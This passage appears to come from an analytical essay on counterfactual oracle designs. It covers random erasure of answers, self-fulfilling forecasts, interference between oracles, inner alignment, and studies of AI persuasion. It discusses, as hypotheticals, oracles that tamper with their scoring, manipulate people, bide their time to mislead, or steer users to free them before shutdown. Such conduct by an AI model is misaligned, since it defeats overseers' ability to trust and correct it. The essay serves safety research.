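|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | Practically zero | Under four days |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% | 10 years |
| 20 | 0.2 | 82% | 500 years |

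At 20 decisions a year, there is one hidden answer every five years on average. Even ten hidden answers a year would provide little reassurance. If the adviser behaved well in all ten, an evaluator could be 95% confident only that it misbehaves in less than 26% of cases. After 100 cases without misbehavior, that limit falls to 3%.

Slow outcomes make this worse. If a question takes five years to resolve, the developer can't score a hidden answer until then, and will probably have replaced the oracle by that time.

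The rate doesn't change an ideal oracle's best answer, but a system that learns from its scores changes only when an erasure actually happens.

Developers can get more data from each erasure by hiding the answers to many questions at once. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this, with a reward equal to the sum of the scores. Hiding 50 profit forecasts together gives 50 scores, but these contain less information than scores from 50 separate erasures, because a recession would affect all the companies. If a tenth of the variation in the scores comes from differences between batches, the 50 scores contain about as much information as eight independent ones, according to the formula for clustered cases.

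Developers can also train the oracle on historical records first, so that it needs fewer hidden cases later. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that these records contain no case in which the oracle's own answer changed the outcome. An oracle trained on them might therefore learn to predict either the world as it would be without its answer or the world as it will be once people have read the answer. Both kinds of oracle fit the records equally well, so developers still need hidden cases to favor the first.

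Random withholding doesn't help when a government faces a one-off decision that could be catastrophic. Suppose an oracle predicts whether a dam will fail. Officials deciding whether to evacuate a city won't accept a 1% chance of getting no answer. If they exempt such questions from random withholding, the oracle's reward no longer depends on its honesty in the cases where honesty matters most.

An oracle trained on everyday questions may still be honest about the dam, but the randomization no longer guarantees it. Christiano's guarantee in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* requires that any case may become a training case, and a capable oracle can easily tell a question about a dam from one about next month's sales.

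### Hiding the answer only inside a model

Holtman's design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* could be used for the dam because the real officials would see every answer. Users face a blank screen only in the oracle's model of the world.

This requires no real erasures, but the answer is only as accurate as the model. The fictional company earns 6 without a published forecast, and 4.2 plus 0.6 times the forecast with one. Suppose the oracle's records contain published forecasts of 10 and 11, followed by profits of 10.2 and 10.8. A straight line through these two points gives a profit of 4.2 at a forecast of zero. If the model treats a blank screen as a forecast of zero, the oracle will answer 4.2, and nothing in its records will contradict this. The true figure is 6, because publishing no forecast has a different effect from publishing a forecast of zero. Erasing a single real forecast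 would reveal the error, because the company would then earn 6.

Holtman acknowledges that perfect learning is generally impossible in a complex environment. Discussing an emergency stop button built on the same principle, Holtman describes how a faulty model could lead a system to accidentally damage its own safeguards. Many techniques reduce this risk, but none can provably eliminate it, so Holtman recommends giving any powerful system several redundant safety mechanisms.

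Rubi and Johannes add a reason why the errors might not be random. Nobody can observe what happens in an imaginary world, so training may favor a version of that world that is easy to predict over an accurate one.

A developer could combine Holtman's design with real erasures by withholding a few answers to everyday questions, using the results to correct the model, and relying on the model where a real erasure would be too dangerous. This still assumes that officials who get no answer in an emergency behave much like people who get no answer on an ordinary day.

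### Asking again, or asking another oracle

Erasing an answer works only if people then go without one, and people who badly want an answer will probably ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking again. If users respond to a hidden answer by consulting a second oracle, the first oracle has to predict a world in which they read the second oracle's answer.

The fictional company shows how much this matters. Suppose that an erasure hides each answer with a probability of 5%, and that users may ask once more if they get no answer. The second oracle knows that nobody will ask a third time, so its best answer is 6. Users have a 95% chance of seeing that answer, and publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. The first oracle's best answer is therefore 0.95 × 7.8 + 0.05 × 6, or about 7.7. The same calculation works for longer chains:

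| Times users may ask again | Best answer to the first question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 9.4 |
| No limit | 10.5 |

If users keep asking until they get an answer, the oracle's best forecast is 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was supposed to avoid.

In the discussion of *Oracle paper*, the post in which Armstrong announced the design, a reader suggested having the oracle assume that all its future answers will be hidden too. Armstrong replied that the oracle's answers would then all describe a very strange world. With an erasure probability of 5%, five answers in a row are hidden about once in three million tries, and by then the user will be frustrated and may behave oddly. Armstrong would rather make erasures rarer than let people ask again. But rarer erasures would leave the oracle with fewer cases to learn from, which is already a problem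 for slow decisions.

Such a ban is hard to enforce. Rubi and Johannes expect users to rephrase a question or break it into parts, and answers to related questions can reveal much of what an erasure hid. An organization could instead make one draw for each subject. If the draw selected a particular company, for example, the AI would answer no questions about it for a month. This is the same remedy as randomizing clinicians instead of visits, and both reduce the number of independent cases.

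Different developers' oracles can interfere with each other even if nobody repeats a question. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. When an erasure hides one oracle's forecast, buyers can still read the other's.

Suppose two such oracles forecast the fictional company's profit, and investors respond to the average of the forecasts they can see. Each developer independently hides 5% of its forecasts. When one forecast is hidden, investors see the other 95% of the time. If both oracles give the same forecast, a, the best one satisfies

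a = 0.95 × (4.2 + 0.6a) + 0.05 × 6

The solution is about 10.0, much closer to the self-fulfilling value of 10.5 than to the 6 that both developers want. Neither oracle gains by manipulating investors, and both can be working as designed.

The problem is more serious for the bank, where a forecast of either 10% or 90% would come true. If one oracle publishes 90%, the other's most accurate forecast is also near 90%, and the same is true of 10%, so the oracles could settle on either.

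A commenter on Dai's post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* noted that this happens when developers don't coordinate their random draws. If both use the same draw, one erasure hides both forecasts, and the best answer is 6 again. Two companies could agree to this, but it would be harder to include every bank, newspaper and foreign laboratory that publishes forecasts. Rubi and Johannes also doubt that anyone can clearly distinguish an oracle from the many other systems that make predictions.

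They conclude that the only sure solution is to have each oracle predict what would happen in a world where oracles don't exist and can't be built. Nobody knows how to train an oracle to do this, because there are no real outcomes from such a world to check its predictions against.

### What the system learns to want

So far, we have assumed that the oracle aims only for a good score on the current question. Training on hidden episodes rewards that aim but may produce a system with a different one. This is called the inner alignment problem.

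In a comment on Dai's post, Turner raised a version of this problem. He worried that an oracle might tamper with the machine that scores it. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual training method, won't optimize for tampering. It adjusts a model after each scored case in the direction that would have reduced its error. Christiano therefore thought the problem belonged under inner alignment. A system that had somehow acquired the aim of tampering could also interfere with its training in many other ways.

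Dai then compared a model that tries to minimize the real distance between its forecast and the outcome with one that tries to minimize the number the scoring machine reports. The two behave identically in every training case without tampering, so the developer can't use those cases to select the first. Even the first model isn't quite safe, because it could reduce the distance by changing the outcome. The developer needs what Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent", one that tries to be accurate while acting as if it had no influence on the outcome, even if it does.

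The commenters also discussed whether an oracle might sacrifice accuracy now to make later questions easier. Ofer described a training method that would encourage this. It replaces the model with a random new one after each failure and keeps the model after each success. Suppose an honest model succeeds in 90% of episodes, while a manipulative one arranges the world so that it succeeds in 99.9%. The honest model lasts ten episodes on average and the manipulative one lasts 1,000. Even if the method is equally likely to produce either, the manipulative model will be in place about 99% of the time. The method uses only the current episode's result, but it still favors models that influence later episodes.

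Dai pointed out that gradient descent works differently, because it moves the model away from anything that makes the current answer worse, even if it would help later. Ofer agreed, but thought the argument might still apply to evolutionary methods, which keep the models that survive. Christiano added that most training methods in use are known to optimize, at least roughly, for performance within each episode.

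Hubinger was less reassured, because a system that cares about the future in general may be simpler, or easier for training to find, than one that cares only about the current episode. Dai replied that gradient descent should gradually reduce such farsightedness, at least in an oracle trained only to match outcomes. But Dai also concluded that training can produce the wrong aim in so many ways that researchers should try to solve the general problem rather than block each one.

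Christiano's reply is a good argument against aims that make hidden answers worse. It is weaker against an aim that rarely affects them. Suppose an oracle values the effect of a misleading published answer at V points, and the same answer would cost it a squared error of d² if an erasure hid it. With an erasure probability of ε, it gains by misleading people if

(1 − ε)V > εd²

For the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5, d² is 20.25. The oracle misleads people if V is above about 1.07 at an erasure rate of 5%, or above about 0.20 at a rate of 1%. The rate therefore matters a good deal for an oracle with even a slight interest in influencing people, although it made no difference to the ideal oracle, for which V is zero.

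An oracle could also answer honestly for years while waiting for one valuable opportunity to mislead people. If 1% of answers are erased at random, people have a 99% chance of reading the misleading answer. Even if that answer is erased, the oracle would be corrected only afterwards.

A reader of *Oracle paper* asked whether Armstrong was just assuming that the AI would behave well. Armstrong answered that developers choose the oracle's reward, so in theory they can limit it to one episode and train the oracle on that. Rubi and Johannes think it at least plausible that training produces an oracle that cares only about the current episode by default, but they are uncertain and know of no way to make this more likely.

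Another reader pointed out that an oracle might consider more than what its answer causes. It could reason that similar oracles in the past probably made the same choice. If it gives an answer that would lead users to free every oracle, it then has some evidence that an earlier oracle already gave such an answer and will free it before the shutdown. This is speculative, but the usual argument for the design doesn't rule it out.

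Developers can protect the scoring machine more directly. Holtman considers an agent whose reward comes from a sensor that counts paperclips. Capping the reward limits what the agent can gain by tampering with the sensor. (A squared-error score is already capped at zero.) Alarms around the equipment can then trigger a penalty of, for example, 200 times the maximum gain from tampering. Even if the agent has a 99% chance of avoiding the alarms, its expected penalty is twice that gain. As before, this works only if the agent's model correctly predicts the alarms.

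Dai lists three further problems that a perfect draw and a sound scoring machine would leave unsolved:

- The oracle might conclude that it is probably in a simulation whose operators will change the training signal at some point. It would then give the answer those operators want.
- The oracle might expect a hostile AI or government to control the records by the time a question is scored. The most accurate forecast is then whatever that hostile party will write down, which could serve its interests.
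- An oracle that can't predict human behavior exactly has to approximate it, and the approximation might act like a person with inhuman values.

Randomization can't fix the second problem, because an erasure hides the oracle's answer from the hostile party, but that party still decides which answer counts as correct. Dai therefore objected to Armstrong and O'Rourke's description of their designs as both safe and useful.

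### Forecasts for a world without the adviser

Even a perfectly honest oracle may become less useful as people come to depend on it. Imagine a port that uses an oracle to forecast how long ships will wait, and schedules its cranes accordingly. Ships used to wait five hours, and with the oracle they wait two. The port has since let its own planners go, so ships wait twelve hours on days when an erasure hides the forecast.

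The oracle correctly learns to answer twelve hours. But a captain who wants to know about tomorrow needs the two-hour figure, and a manager who asks what the port gained by adopting the oracle needs to compare two hours with five. The twelve-hour figure is useful mainly for planning what to do if the oracle fails. This is another case of the carry-over problem, which gets worse as more of the port's work depends on the forecasts.

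Predicting a world that never had oracles would avoid the twelve-hour answer, but that world may be too different from ours. Rubi and Johannes suggest that people there might still produce useful research on AI safety, but not good policies for delaying powerful AI.

They prefer to replace the hidden answer with one from a simpler system that gives a fixed set of probabilities. The oracle then predicts what would happen if people read the simple system's forecast. This keeps the imagined world close to the real one and gives people less reason to look for another oracle. For example, in a random 1% of cases, a port could show a forecast based on last year's averages. Another option is a reported set of probabilities, as in Heitzig's proposal.

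### Advice that no program can score

The port's forecasts are easy to check, but people will want a very capable adviser to write strategies, laws and research plans, which no program can reliably score. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that even a simple question about whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment when an erasure hides the answer.

They propose a second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, for harder questions. It chooses from a short list of answers that its developers consider safe, so it can't write a persuasive message. People read every answer and can judge the results. For example, a funder choosing a research project would support both the oracle's suggestion and a project drawn at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its suggestion turned out.

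If the developers rely on short answers instead of hidden ones, the oracle can still pick an answer that comes true because people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. Several short answers can also combine into a long one. If the developers consider 5 bits safe, an oracle can choose among 32 answers. Two oracles that each provide half of a 10-bit answer can together choose among 1,024, and some of those combinations may be dangerous even though each half is safe.

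The funder's judgment is also a weak point. When people's opinions determine the reward, an adviser can raise it by changing those opinions instead of giving better advice.

### How easily AI changes people's minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Compared with a neutral chat, champion debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing.

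AI also changed what people did with their money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The most worrying result for using people to grade an AI's advice is that participants were poor at recognizing false claims. Whether they felt that the persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. They also felt that they had learned about as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

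The results also suggest two ways to reduce an adviser's influence, though neither removes it entirely. An organization could keep the adviser's answers short and ask people to grade them months later, when they can also see how some of the advice turned out. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Among people who answered again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

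Covert persuasion seems to be much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

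| Type of persuasion | Change in standard deviations | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments | 0.034 | 1 point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 points |

Velez and colleagues argue that chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations, so survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) also finds no evidence that AI's success at persuading people in these studies has carried over outside them.

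This is reassuring about voters, who can ignore a chatbot, but less so about people who grade an adviser's work, because they have to read what it writes. An adviser also discusses the subject it is being judged on every time, whereas the covert chatbot could address the policy only when it came up. Even a small bias can matter when the true effect is small. In the earlier hospital example, the entire benefit of the advice was one percentage point, so a one-point shift in reviewers' judgments could make a useless adviser appear equally beneficial.

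In both experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade people, so the results show what it can do, not what it would learn to do if it were rewarded for people's approval. An evaluator could investigate what it would learn by hiding the adviser's arguments from a random share of graders and comparing their judgments with those of the other graders. Graders could judge a finished bridge or a patient's recovery without the adviser's explanation, but they couldn't judge a legal argument or a research plan this way, because the text to be hidden is the advice they are grading.
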